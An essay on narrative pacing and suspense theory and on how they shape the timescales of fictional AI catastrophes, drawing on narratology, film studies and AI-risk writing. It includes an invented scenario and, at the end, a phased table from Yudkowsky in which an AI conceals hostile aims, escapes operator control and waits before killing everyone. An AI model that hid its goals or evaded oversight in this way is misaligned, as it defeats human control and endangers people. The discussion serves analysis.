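# Narrative pacing and the timescales of fictional AI catastrophe

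## Time in stories and time in AI catastrophes

Narrative pacing is the way a storyteller distributes time among events, giving some a long scene and others a sentence, and leaving some out. In novels, films and television series about artificial intelligence (AI), the catastrophe is most often a machine revolt or the rule of a computer over people, and it usually lasts between a few days and a few decades. People who study the risks of AI also describe catastrophes outside that range. Some think that a very capable system could take control within hours or less, before anyone had organised a response. Others describe a slow loss of human influence in which nobody ever seizes power. Stories of either sort are uncommon. One possible reason is that an audience has to be able to follow the events and remain in doubt about the outcome for most of the story.

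Judging that explanation takes some vocabulary from narratology, the academic study of how stories work, and some from the discussion of AI risk.

### Story time and telling time

Story time is the time that passes for the characters, and telling time is the length of the telling, in minutes on screen or in pages. The German scholar Günther Müller drew this distinction in the 1940s, according to the entry *Time* in the *Living Handbook of Narratology*. He saw no basic difference between measuring the telling in minutes and in printed pages. Gérard Genette, the French literary theorist who wrote *Narrative Discourse* (1972), was more cautious. People read at different speeds, so a page has no fixed duration, as a film does. He therefore defined the speed of a written narrative as the relation between the story's duration, from seconds to years, and the text's length, in lines and pages.

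No real story keeps that speed constant. Genette argued that novelists settled on four of the available speeds: pause, scene, summary and ellipsis. Ordinary conversation has them too. Suppose a woman spends ten minutes telling a colleague about a two-week holiday. In the table, ST is story time, NT is Genette's symbol for the conventional time of the narrative (in effect, telling time), and *n* is any amount above zero.

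| Speed | Relation | In the holiday story |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | NT = *n*, ST = 0 | She describes the hire car while nothing happens |
| Scene | NT = ST | She repeats her quarrel with the hire-car clerk, line by line |
| Summary | NT < ST | "It rained all week and we mostly read" |
| Ellipsis | NT = 0, ST = *n* | "Anyway, by the second Thursday..." |

A woman recounting a fortnight might, for example, spend half of her account on a quarrel that took five of the fortnight's 20,160 minutes. A scene is treated as lasting as long as the events it describes, but this is a convention, since written dialogue records the words and leaves out how fast people spoke them and how long they were silent. *Why Literary Time is Measured in Minutes* (Underwood, 2018) found little solid evidence for a strict division between scene and summary and treated the two as parts of one continuum.

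Narrative speed can vary enormously. Genette's main example is Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, where a reception of two or three hours takes up 150 pages and a gap of twelve years gets three lines. Genette put the extremes, very roughly, at a page for a minute and a page for a century. Prose can therefore narrate a catastrophe of any length.

Summary can compress any span of years into a paragraph, but Genette found no standard form that does the opposite and takes longer to tell events than they took to happen. Such a form would amount to a scene in slow motion. Genette thought it was feasible as an experiment, and the nearest example was Claude Mauriac's novel *L'Agrandissement* (1963), which spends some two hundred pages on two minutes. Even there, the length comes from memories and other insertions rather than from stretching the two minutes themselves. A novelist narrating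 a four-second takeover would likewise have to fill the pages with something other than the takeover.

Writers can use summary to cover long timescales, but it leaves out the details of what people did and said. Genette estimates that, because summary is so brief, it probably takes up only a limited part of even the classical novel. It usually connects one scene to the next, but a change that takes eighty years may not happen in any particular scene.

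### Takeoff, takeover and aftermath

An AI catastrophe has at least three durations, and people who call one "fast" or "slow" often run them together.

Takeoff is the growth of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The best-known scale for its speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Matthew Barnett's survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom measured the clock time between a system of about human level and one far more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

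Other writers measure takeoff differently. Tom Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, preferred to look at fields outside computing, such as batteries and spacecraft, and ask how many years of progress at the old human pace they would make in one calendar year. The research group AI Impacts describes takeoff as something like AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. That description mixes ability with power, which is a reason to time AI's rise to power separately.

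In a takeover, AI systems seize control from humans. This is separate from takeoff, because a system far beyond human ability might never attempt a takeover, and a weaker one might succeed against a divided or inattentive opponent. A takeover is decisive once humans can no longer change the outcome, and its duration is measured from the first move to that point.

Aftermath is the time when humans keep resisting or live under the result. They may resist for years after a decisive takeover without knowing it was decisive.

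An invented case shows how far the three can differ. A research system improves from the level of a good engineer to well beyond every human expert in four days. It conceals this for a year. Then, in six hours one night, it cuts off power grids, satellites and military communications across the world. Thousands of people escape to the mountains and fight its machines for thirty years before they lose. The catastrophe can defensibly be said to have lasted four days, six hours or thirty years. A film set in the twenty-second year of the war would give its audience the impression of a long, grinding struggle, although the growth in ability and the loss of control were both very quick. The pattern could easily be reversed, with a takeoff of twenty years, a takeover in one afternoon and no aftermath because nobody survives.

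*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that does not fit the timescale of a takeover, because humans lose influence without any coordinated grab for power by machines. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. If AI replaces that work, the systems stop depending on people, and deliberate steering weakens too. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Losses in one domain then lead to losses in another, as when companies use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. The scenario ends with humanity unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly unable to feed itself.

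"Gradual" here means that the process involves no sudden jump or coup, and that there is no date on which control changed hands. The process could in principle run its course within one lifetime or over several.

A slow loss of control might not be this quiet. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Past technologies, by contrast, met with mobilisation, backlash and reversals. On this view, a slow loss of control would probably involve open social conflict, some of it set off by the mere expectation of very powerful AI. This sociological objection also matters for fiction, because plots usually depend on conflict.

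### "Slow" takeoff and the calendar

In the AI literature, "slow takeoff" often means a few years, though readers from outside the field will tend to think of generations. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in an essay whose abstract describes a continuous acceleration spread across many actors (*Takeoff speeds*, 2018), defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes slow takeoff similarly, with economies perhaps growing by 10 to 30% annually before they accelerate further. In Cotra's version of the slow view, the world likewise goes from automated science to something out of science fiction within years. Most of these scenarios would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

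Confusingly, "slow" came to mean "smooth". Raymond Arnold complained about this in a post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Arnold argued that a smooth takeoff might well finish earlier than a sudden one, because AI would help to build better AI throughout, rather than only near the end. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Davidson disliked the usual terms for the same reason. Even well-informed readers disagreed about how long Christiano's "slow" takeoff would last. One commenter on Arnold's post put it at about a year and a half, while another thought Christiano had expected something like five to ten years. Another suggestion in the discussion was to replace the adjectives with units of time, as in a days-long, years-long or decades-long takeoff. Units are much better for comparing real forecasts with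 novels and films, since a years-long takeoff is about as long as the action of many ordinary novels.

### The pacing filter

The pacing filter is the tendency of storytelling to select and reshape events so that their timescale suits a plot. Applied to AI, the claim is that fiction writers favour catastrophes that last from days to decades, and mostly leave out those that end in seconds or take generations. The pacing filter concerns what happens in stories, whereas Bostrom's term "good-story bias" refers to people's tendency to overrate the probability of futures that make good stories.

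Selection differs from reshaping. A writer selects by dropping the idea of a takeover that nobody notices until it is complete, because there is nothing to tell. The writer could instead keep the idea and reshape it, for example by having the machine overlook one bunker or by giving the heroes an off switch at the far end of a corridor.

The claim cannot apply equally to all three clocks. A plot needs a stretch in which the characters know of the danger and can still do something about it, or at least believe they can. The filter should therefore have the most effect on the window for intervention, which runs from when people notice the danger to when nothing they do can stop it, and on the part of the aftermath in which people still hope to win. Takeoff can be instantaneous and the first strike can be over in a night, as long as some contest comes before or after. A film in which the whole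 contest lasted an instant would count against the claim, but one in which a computer becomes superhuman in an instant and then fights a war for decades does not.

Inferring these durations from a work takes some care. The entry *Time* lists the textual signs that establish story time: a date, an interval such as "five years later", a stated period, or a suggestion of how long something took. Many stories date the war but leave the timing of the takeoff vague, so any duration inferred for the takeoff is weak evidence.

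The clearest evidence against the pacing filter would be many successful works that spend most of their length on a takeover finished in seconds, or on a loss of control that unfolds over generations without a seizure of power or a compressed crisis to represent it. A few exceptions would not be enough, because the claim is that such works are rare.

Another way to test whether plot limits the timescale is to compare stories of different lengths. If it does, a television serial or a chronicle of future centuries should allow for longer catastrophes than a two-hour film. If the spread of durations is the same in every form, that would suggest some other cause.

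Writers may prefer middling timescales because they think them likely, not because they suit the plot. Comparing fiction with nonfiction forecasts from the same years would help separate these explanations. If the forecasts clustered in the same range as the novels, pacing would explain little of the preference. It would also help to know whether the preference survived once writers were familiar with the idea of a very fast takeover. If it didn't, their earlier ignorance of the idea would be a better explanation than pacing.

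If Jedlička's objection is right and slow losses of control would come with strikes, bans and street fighting, a novelist who puts a revolt into the story of a long decline may be portraying society's response accurately rather than bending the timescale to suit a plot.

The claim also risks becoming impossible to refute. Someone who counts every long war as a stretched takeover and every short one as an exception will find support for the filter everywhere. A critic can avoid this by deciding which clock is at issue, and where "middling" begins and ends, before looking at the works.

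## How much time fits in a page, a scene or a film

A page of modern fiction covers, on average, about half an hour of the characters' lives, according to Underwood, a literary scholar at the University of Illinois who measured how the pace of novels had changed since the early eighteenth century. This figure gives a rough idea of how long a catastrophe a novelist can narrate in detail, as running times and the usual structure of popular films do for filmmakers.

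### Half an hour a page

Underwood and two graduate students, Sabrina Lee and Jessica Mercado, split up ninety novels spanning almost three centuries. They picked some at random from a large digital library and others because they were bestsellers or belonged to the academic canon. From each novel they took sixteen passages of roughly 250 words, a little less than a page. Four came from the first and last 500 words, and a computer chose the other twelve at random from the middle. Whoever was assigned the novel then estimated how much time each passage narrated.

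The readers needed rules for counting the time that characters describe. When the monster in *Frankenstein* tells a story that extends beyond the passage, they counted the month the story covers, not the hour or so the monster spends talking. When a character mentions a whole childhood in a few lines of dialogue, they counted only the minute or two it would take to say those lines.

Underwood averaged the estimates on a logarithmic scale, where the step from fifteen minutes to an hour is as large as the step from six hours to a day. This keeps a few passages that cover very long periods from dominating the average. For example, the ordinary average of ten minutes and a thousand minutes is 505 minutes, but the logarithmic average is 100.

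On this measure, 250 words covered several days in the early eighteenth century and about thirty minutes in the twentieth, roughly a hundredfold change. Giving less weight to openings and endings, which the sample over-represents, reduces the change to seventyfold. Canonical novels, bestsellers and randomly chosen books showed no consistent difference. On six novels that all three people read, their estimates correlated at 0.78 (1 would be perfect agreement). They disagreed about some passages, such as the opening of *Ivanhoe*, where it is unclear whether a forest's survival from the twelfth century to Walter Scott's day counts as 600 years of narration.

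Pace varies very widely between novels in every century, and a great deal within each book, so half an hour a page is a poor guide to any particular novel. Someone comparing eight or ten novels from memory could easily see no trend.

Underwood also found that the pace was already falling quickly in the eighteenth century and that the fall stopped, or even reversed, in the early twentieth. This contradicts Genette, who thought that novelists had alternated scene and summary fairly steadily until the end of the nineteenth century, when Proust replaced summary with ellipsis. Ellipses did become more common, but they remained too rare to explain the change in pace. Popular nineteenth-century novels such as *Ivanhoe* and *East Lynne* were among the books that led the slowdown.

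Slower novels tend to have more dialogue and, especially, more physical description. Underwood did not find a similar slowdown in biographies, although the sample was small, so narrating minute by minute may be a habit that fiction in particular acquired. Underwood illustrates the older style with Daniel Defoe's *A Journal of the Plague Year*, whose narrator can treat a week of epidemic and its 388 deaths as a single event. Defoe's method would suit a slow catastrophe that happens to a whole society, but most stories about AI were written after novelists had begun to narrate minute by minute.

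Later work supports the trend, though the evidence is uneven. In *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction* (2023), Underwood describes how Greg Yauney trained a word-counting program on the labelled passages in 2019. Its estimates correlated with those of new readers at only 0.35, but across thousands of books it reproduced the same long decline. For his own 2023 experiment, Underwood had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 estimate the time in 121 of the old passages, which tested the method but did not measure the trend again. GPT-4's estimates correlated with the human ones at 0.68, compared with 0.74 between human readers.

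Other tests of language models from that period gave weaker results. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, gave GPT-4o ten worked examples and got a rank correlation of 0.49 with the human estimates. A much smaller model trained on hundreds of labelled passages reached 0.78. GPT-4 might also do better on novels it had memorised. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, found a hint of this for the most thoroughly memorised tenth of their books, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they compared the top and bottom fifths.

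### From pages to a whole novel

A 100,000-word novel that covers thirty minutes of story time every 250 words would span 200 hours, or a little over eight days. That pace is generous. If story time matched reading time, at 250 words a minute, the novel would cover less than seven hours.

Underwood warns against working out a real novel's span this way. How much time a passage seems to cover depends on how much text the reader considers at once, and stories do not move forward at an even rate. A long jump in time also barely changes the logarithmic average. If one of the 400 passages in the imaginary novel skipped ten years, the average would rise only from thirty minutes to about thirty-one, while the story would last ten years instead of eight days. Ocal, Singh and Finlayson's method in *Estimating Narrative Durations* avoids multiplication by extracting a timeline of events from the text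 and estimating how long each event lasts.

The eight-day figure still illustrates how much time a novelist can show at the modern pace without skipping or compressing more than usual. Some novels stay within it. Near the end of Raymond Chandler's *The Big Sleep*, the detective Philip Marlowe rings a doorbell and notes that he first rang it five days earlier. But novels commonly cover twenty or thirty years, as Underwood points out, and science fiction often covers centuries. In such books, a few pages of summary or a few gaps have to account for almost all of the time.

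### Films and their gaps

Films have less room. *The evolution of pace in popular movies* (Cutting, 2016) found an average running time of 108 minutes among 210 popular English-language films released between 1915 and 2015, though the sample excluded films longer than two and a half hours. A film told entirely in scene covers only its own running time. Alfred Hitchcock's *Rope* (1948), for example, takes place in one room in real time and lasts 80 minutes. Hitchcock considered it a stunt and a failure, according to *Large-scale narrative events in popular cinema* (Cutting and Armstrong, 2019).

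Most films use cuts to cover more time than they run. *Narrative theory and the dynamics of popular movies* (Cutting, 2016) reports that a new scene, or a shorter fragment of one, begins every 55 seconds on average. The roughly two dozen films in its sample averaged 49 shifts in time each, counting flashbacks and dreams as well as jumps forward. If a 108-minute film had 49 jumps forward of one day each, its story would last about seven weeks. If each jump were a year, the story would last about 49 years.

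Real films vary just as widely. Ohio State University's online textbook chapter *Narrative 2* cites *Bicycle Thieves*, which covers three days in 90 minutes, and *Citizen Kane*, which covers seventy years of a man's life in two hours. Its third example, *Rashomon*, spends two hours telling the violence of a single hour in a forest four times, through four different storytellers. Repetition can thus give a brief event more screen time than it took to happen, provided that the witnesses' accounts differ.

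### Acts and turning points

Popular films also tend to change direction at regular intervals. Syd Field, the author of an influential screenwriting manual, divided a two-hour film into three acts of about 30, 60 and 30 minutes. The film scholar Kristin Thompson (2008), in *Times go by turns*, argues that most Hollywood films have four parts of roughly equal length:

- The setup introduces the characters and their goals.
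- The complicating action puts them in a new situation.
- The development holds them up with delays and obstacles.
- The climax settles the outcome.

Each part usually lasts 25 to 35 minutes, and longer films have more parts. Thompson thinks filmmakers had worked out by the mid-1910s that a story should go no more than about half an hour without a major change.

Thompson had timed the parts of 73 four-part films, and Cutting reports that their average lengths ran from 24.6 minutes for the climax to 27.8 for the complicating action. These figures depend on Thompson's judgement of where each part begins, so Cutting looked for physical evidence of the parts in 150 films. Shot lengths rose and fell over the films in a pattern that fitted four parts. Cutting and Armstrong then asked students to divide seven films they had not seen before. The students' divisions broadly matched those of film scholars,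 although the correlation was only 0.42 for the science-fiction puzzle film *Source Code*. The reason the parts last about half an hour is less clear. Thompson suspected a limit to viewers' attention, while the film historian David Bordwell wondered whether the pattern was left over from the days when projectionists had to stop and change reels.

Turning points separate the parts, and in Thompson's account they almost always concern the characters' goals. One of the examples is *Terminator 2* (1991), a film about preventing a future war with machines. At the end of the setup, the boy John Connor discovers that the Terminator, a robot sent back from the future, must obey him, and he decides to rescue his mother, Sarah, from an asylum. At the end of the complicating action, Sarah realises that the war can be prevented and sets out to kill Dyson, the engineer whose work will lead to it. At the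 end of the development, the heroes steal a crucial computer chip and continue with their plan to destroy it. All three turning points fall within the window for intervention.

Acts divide up a film's running time, so they do not fix how long the story lasts. Half an hour of film can cover half an hour or half a century. But turning points imply a rough minimum for the story's length. The characters in a four-part film have to learn or decide something about three times, and act on it each time. People usually need at least an hour or two for that, and often days, so a ten-second takeover would be too short for any of it.

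A takeover that nobody notices is also awkward to tell as a film. Thompson found that protagonists usually know about the events that form turning points, or learn of them soon afterwards. The audience can find out somewhat earlier. In *Demolition Man* (1993), viewers learn after 54 minutes that the apparently kind leader of a future Los Angeles is a villain, and the hero starts to find out at 74 minutes. That gap lasts 20 minutes, whereas the characters in a film about an unnoticed takeover would never discover who is in control.

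The limit is looser for long stories. If one character's goals hold the plot together, the action tends to fit within that character's lifetime, as in *Citizen Kane*. Thompson describes what Hollywood films usually do rather than a rule, so films from other traditions could differ on all of these points.

### What can be shown directly

The table applies the same arithmetic to the invented catastrophe described earlier and to a ten-second takeover, showing what each would require if the storyteller skipped nothing. The figures are illustrative and do not predict the length of any real work.

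| Event | Words, at 30 minutes per 250 words | Films of 108 minutes, in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second takeover | 1 or 2 | about 1/650 of a film |
| Six-hour takeover | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Four-day takeoff | 48,000 | 53 |
| Thirty-year war | about 131 million | about 146,000 |

Direct showing works best for events that last from several minutes to about two hours in a film, or up to about a week in a novel. A film can cover days or weeks by skipping short periods when little important happens, such as nights and journeys. When events last years or decades, both forms have to leave out or compress nearly everything. Events that last seconds are easy to show, but they fill almost none of the work.

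Summary can still cover years or centuries, as it does in Olaf Stapledon's novels about the far future. Whether the skipped time contains the catastrophe probably matters more. A film can show three battles and leave out most of a thirty-year war, because the audience will assume the missing years held more fighting. If people lose their influence through thousands of small changes over eighty years, a jump of twenty years leaves out the process the story is about. The audience then sees only that things have got worse, and someone has to explain why.

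## Why suspense needs an outcome that stays open

Hitchcock explained suspense to the director François Truffaut with the example of a bomb under a table. Two people are having a dull conversation when the bomb goes off. If the audience knew nothing about the bomb, they get about fifteen seconds of surprise. If they have seen an anarchist plant it, know that it will explode at one o'clock, and can see a clock showing a quarter to one, the same conversation gives them fifteen minutes of suspense, and they long to warn the characters.

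The explosion is equally quick in both versions. The extra minutes come before it, while the audience knows about the danger but doesn't know whether the two people will leave in time, find the bomb or die. A fast catastrophe can therefore follow a long period of suspense, provided the audience has some warning. The characters need no warning, so suspense can begin before the window for intervention opens.

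*Hitchcock, Lessing, and the bomb under the table* (Bordwell, 2013) traces the idea to the German dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, who wrote in the 1760s: "Whoever is struck down in a moment, I can only pity for a moment." By the 1910s and 1920s, writers of playwriting manuals generally preferred suspense to surprise. One of them, George Pierce Baker, added that suspense also helps characterisation, because an audience waiting for an outcome has to think about the characters' temperaments and motives. Hitchcock made an exception for stories whose main attraction is a twist ending, and surprise is central to *Psycho*.

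### A budget of uncertainty

Three economists later turned this intuition into a mathematical model. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, imagine an audience following a story through *T* periods. A period is a step at which new information arrives, such as a chapter of a mystery or a point in a tennis match. In each period the audience gives every possible ending a probability, μ. Suspense depends on how much that probability might change in the next period, and surprise on how much it has just changed:

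- Suspense now = *u*(expected value of the sum, over all endings, of (next μ − present μ)²)
- Surprise now = *u*(sum, over all endings, of (present μ − previous μ)²)

The function *u* converts these quantities into enjoyment. It rises more slowly as they grow, so doubling the variation in a single period less than doubles the enjoyment. The economists' main example of *u* is the square root.

Suppose a viewer gives the heroes a 50% chance of success, and the next scene will raise it to 60% or lower it to 40% with equal probability. The squared change is 0.01 for each of the two endings, success and failure, or 0.02 in total. Suspense is the square root of that total, about 0.14. If the next scene cannot affect the outcome, suspense is zero, even though the viewer is as uncertain as possible, because suspense in this model requires uncertainty that may soon shrink.

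The model also assumes that the audience's beliefs are correct on average. Readers who are 90% sure that the butler did it should turn out to be right 90% of the time. Readers therefore can't predict which way their beliefs will move next, since a reader who expected to become more suspicious of the butler should be more suspicious already. This makes the changes uncorrelated, so their variances add to a fixed total, provided the story eventually reveals its ending. That total is the initial uncertainty, Φ, which is the sum of μ(1 − μ) over all endings. For two equally likely endings, Φ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

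Ely and colleagues call this total a "budget of variance". A storyteller who starts from given odds cannot enlarge it and can only choose when to use it. Because *u* rises more and more slowly, using the budget evenly gives the most suspense, for a total of *T*·*u*(Φ/*T*). The economists compare two mystery novels. In one, clues arrive throughout. In the other, nothing happens for a third of the book, a single chapter names the murderer, and nothing happens afterwards. Both resolve the same uncertainty, but nearly all the chapters in the second create no suspense.

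An outcome can stay open even when one side is far ahead. If a story with two possible endings starts at even odds and follows the most suspenseful pattern, the audience is 75% sure of one ending after a quarter of the periods and about 85% sure at the halfway point. A small chance of a large reversal maintains the suspense. In a story of a hundred periods, that chance is about 1% per period at the quarter mark, and a reversal there would cut the audience's confidence from 75% to about 25%. By the time the audience is 95% sure, the chance is only about 0.3% per period, but a reversal would be nearly total. Such a story contains about one reversal on average. Machines can therefore appear to be winning for most of a film without any loss of suspense, as long as the audience believes they could still lose.

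### Sudden and slow catastrophes in the model

Ely and colleagues do not discuss catastrophes, so the following figures are only illustrations. These figures use the square root for *u* and assume two possible endings, disaster and rescue.

| Story | Uncertainty resolved | Periods | Total suspense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, resolved at once | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1% chance of disaster, resolved at once | 0.0198 | 1 | 0.14 |
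| Even odds, resolved evenly | 0.5 | 100 | 7.1 |
| Even odds, only 1% of the uncertainty resolved | 0.005 | 100 | 0.71 |

The second row represents a sudden takeover that the audience had hardly considered. If the disaster happens, the surprise is about 1.4, twice what it would be at even odds, but it lasts only one period. In the third row, the audience knows about the danger and learns a little more in each of a hundred periods, so the total is 100 × √0.005, or about 7.1.

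The last row corresponds to a slow decline. Much may happen in its hundred periods, but almost none of it changes the audience's estimate of how the story will end. Each period resolves 0.00005 of uncertainty, so total suspense is 100 × √0.00005, or about 0.71, no more than a single decisive period produces. If the audience thinks from the start that the decline is inevitable, there is even less uncertainty to resolve.

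Comparing one period with a hundred exaggerates the advantage of length. In the model, dividing a story into more periods always allows more suspense. Ely and colleagues consider this unappealing and suggest dividing the total by √*T* when the number of periods, *T*, is arbitrary. The third story's score then falls from 7.1 to 0.71, the same as the first's. But a film about a sudden takeover still has to fill two hours. If one of its hundred periods resolves everything and the other ninety-nine resolve nothing, its adjusted score is 0.07, the same as the slow decline's. Spreading the uncertainty evenly therefore still scores ten times higher after the adjustment.

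A period in the formula can also cover any amount of story time. A hundred revelations could take an hour or a century, so the formula doesn't favour days over decades. It favours events that give the audience many pieces of news about the outcome. The preference for middling timescales must come from something else, such as the hours or days that human characters usually need to learn something and act on it.

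The open outcome can be smaller than the fate of humanity. In one extension of the model, the audience cares about some endings more than others. A reader may want to know whether the protagonist is the murderer, for example, but not care which minor character did it if the protagonist didn't. A writer can let the world collapse on the first page and still create suspense about whether one family survives.

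### Tests with cards and video games

Researchers can calculate exact probabilities in a card game, which is very hard to do for a novel or a film. In *The critical moment is coming* (2019), Li, Bramley and Gureckis therefore used a game resembling blackjack to test the model on 263 people. Players drew cards from a small deck and tried to keep their total below a limit. Before each draw, they saw two possible cards and rated their suspense from 1 to 5. They then spun an animated wheel to choose between the cards, although the researchers had fixed the result in advance.

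In the experiment, some players lost as soon as their total reached 7. Others lost only if their final total was 3 or more, and cards with negative values could bring a high total back down. So the same card could decide the game under one rule and hardly matter under the other. The researchers used a computer search to find card sequences for which the model predicted very different levels of suspense.

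The differences in reported suspense correlated at 0.80 with the predicted differences. Both groups saw the same cards, so the differences in reported suspense must have come from what the cards meant under each rule.

Li and colleagues tested which of seven measures of suspense best fitted each of 263 people. The expected absolute change in belief was best for 131 people, while the squared change in Ely and colleagues' exact formula was best for only 7. For 52 people the best measure was how uncertain the outcome was at that moment, and for 40 it was how close the cards might bring them to the limit.

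Gradual revelation still scores higher if the measure uses the absolute change in belief. At even odds, a single revelation scores 0.5, because the audience's belief moves from 50% to either zero or 100%. Over a hundred periods the maximum is roughly 4, according to a limiting formula from Ely and colleagues. They give the formula for surprise, but the expected total is the same. The best pattern changes from rare large reversals to many small swings. Ely and colleagues compare the first to football, where a goal is rare and matters a great deal, and the second to basketball, where teams score every minute.

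The experiment also found some suspense where the model predicts none. In two of the games, no card could change the result. Players gave the lowest possible suspense rating about 72% of the time in one of these games, but only 53% of the time in the other, where they were always close to the limit and ended up losing. Some players apparently felt suspense because a loss was near, even though the result was certain. A later and larger study, *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (Li, Bramley and Gureckis, 2021), supported the general theory across many variants of the game. Most of the simpler rules of thumb could not explain how suspense rose and fell.

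Ratings may not reflect what keeps people watching. In *Suspense and Surprise in Media Product Design*, Simonov, Ursu and Zheng (2022) studied when viewers left live broadcasts on Twitch, a video-game streaming site. Their sample covered 104 tournament games of the team shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, with 2,712 rounds and about 1.39 million viewers. They used the results of 35,195 games to estimate what a well-informed viewer would believe at each score.

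When suspense was one standard deviation higher, viewers were 0.27 percentage points less likely to leave in a given round. An average of 4.7% of registered viewers left per round, so this is a reduction of about 6%. Surprise had no detectable effect. Simonov and colleagues also found that suspense had no detectable effect on people deciding whether to join a broadcast, who could not yet see the score. This makes it less likely that advertising or word of mouth explains the result. Differences in suspense accounted for about 9% of the range in how much audiences grew by the final round.

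Studies of other games also find that suspense matters, but they disagree about surprise. *Unscripted Drama* (Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues, 2020) found that suspense and surprise both helped to explain the minute-by-minute size of Premier League television audiences. *Passive vs. Active Attention to Baseball Telecasts* found that viewers valued suspense more than surprise. In a study of 80 men's tennis matches, surprise had two to five times the effect of suspense, according to the review in *Beliefs That Entertain* (Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues, 2024). *Beliefs That Entertain* itself used data from 2.8 million matches of the online game *League of Legends* and found that players were more likely to start another match after more suspenseful ones, and less likely to after more surprising ones.

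Sports and video games have a score and a known set of results, but readers of a story may not know what the possible endings are. Wilmot and Keller (2020), in *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation*, addressed this problem by using a language model to represent the state of a story after each sentence as a list of numbers. They could then measure expected changes in the story itself instead of in beliefs about its ending.

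More direct evidence comes from *Creating Suspenseful Stories* (2024), in which 90 participants compared pairs of computer-generated stories. About 58% found the version with planted clues more suspenseful, 11% preferred the version without them, and the rest saw no difference. This supports Hitchcock's advice to prepare the audience, but the study did not test whether suspense is greatest when a writer spreads the uncertainty evenly.

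### Audiences who know the ending

Greek tragedies often reveal the disaster at the start. Lessing defended this practice and thought that spectators became more involved the longer they had foreseen the outcome. Bordwell considers this suspense, though of a different kind from Hitchcock's. In the model, an ending that the audience already knows creates no suspense. Nearly every story leaves some question open, such as how and when the disaster will come, so the model can't be tested if any open question counts as an uncertain outcome.

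People also enjoy watching thrillers again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Suspense* asks how viewers can feel suspense when they know what will happen, if suspense requires uncertainty. *Confronting a Paradox* sets out the conflict as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Suspense requires uncertainty.
- Knowing the outcome removes uncertainty.
- People feel suspense about some stories whose outcome they know.

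The psychologist Richard Gerrig proposed that absorbed viewers momentarily forget what they know about the outcome. The philosopher Aaron Smuts rejected the claim that suspense requires uncertainty, arguing that it needs only a strong desire to change events that one cannot affect. Hitchcock's viewers who long to shout a warning have that desire, and would still have it on a second viewing.

Even first-time viewers may have little real uncertainty about the outcome. *Toward a general psychological model of tension and suspense* notes that the good side usually wins in Hollywood films. A viewer who is 99% sure that the good side will win has an initial uncertainty of only 0.0198, yet such films can be very suspenseful. Perhaps viewers do not apply their knowledge of the genre to the scene in front of them. That would conflict with the model's assumption of correct beliefs, which *The Challenge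 and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) identifies as key.

The evidence on spoilers is disputed. Revealing everything at once produces the least possible suspense in the model, but Ely and colleagues cite researchers who concluded from an experiment that readers prefer spoiled stories. Ely and colleagues are sceptical because the preference appeared only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, not when they wrote it into the story. The announcement might have led readers to guess what the experimenters wanted to hear.

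The model describes a tendency in what holds audiences' attention, and these exceptions show that writers can succeed without following it. A rival theory leads to a similar conclusion about pacing. Köppe and Onea (2023), in *The nearly missed account of narrative suspense*, argue that readers feel suspense when they repeatedly seem about to get the answer to a story's main question. Their example is Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Brazilian Cat", in which a man is trapped in a dungeon with a large predator. Readers wonder whether his cousin will let him out, whether he can hold the cage shut, and whether he is safe on top of it. Any of the answers could settle whether the animal will hurt him, but each one leaves him in danger.

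Köppe and Onea compare a near miss in a story to one on a slot machine, where a gambler sees two cherries and then a lemon. Near misses can excite even people who know the odds, so they might also excite a reader who knows the ending. But a story needs several moments at which the main question could be settled. A ten-second takeover has little room for them, and a decline of thousands of small changes may not contain any.

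## Takeovers that are over too fast to dramatize

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn exchanged written comments about how an AI takeover might end. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds work on AI risk. Yudkowsky described a catastrophe in which people notice nothing wrong until everyone dies, all within about three seconds of each other.

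The AI in this account has been secretly hostile for some time. It could act sooner, but waiting raises its chance of success from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%, and it acts only when any further gain is too small to be worth the delay. Yudkowsky imagined people unknowingly living through about a week of this. By then the AI has raised their chance of losing to 99.999% and is waiting to raise it slightly further. For a machine that thinks fast enough, the wait might be equivalent to millions of years.

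Yudkowsky divided the approach to this ending into phases:

| Phase | What the AI does | What people notice |
|---|---|---|
| Overt plotting | Plans against its operators without realising that it should hide this | Warning signs, which they may explain away |
| Hiding and biding | Conceals its aims while it gains ability | A system that seems to behave well |
| Escape | Gets beyond its operators' control | Probably nothing |
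| Doomed | Rates its chance of winning above 90% and waits to be surer | Nothing |
| Terminal | Acts | Everyone dies within seconds |

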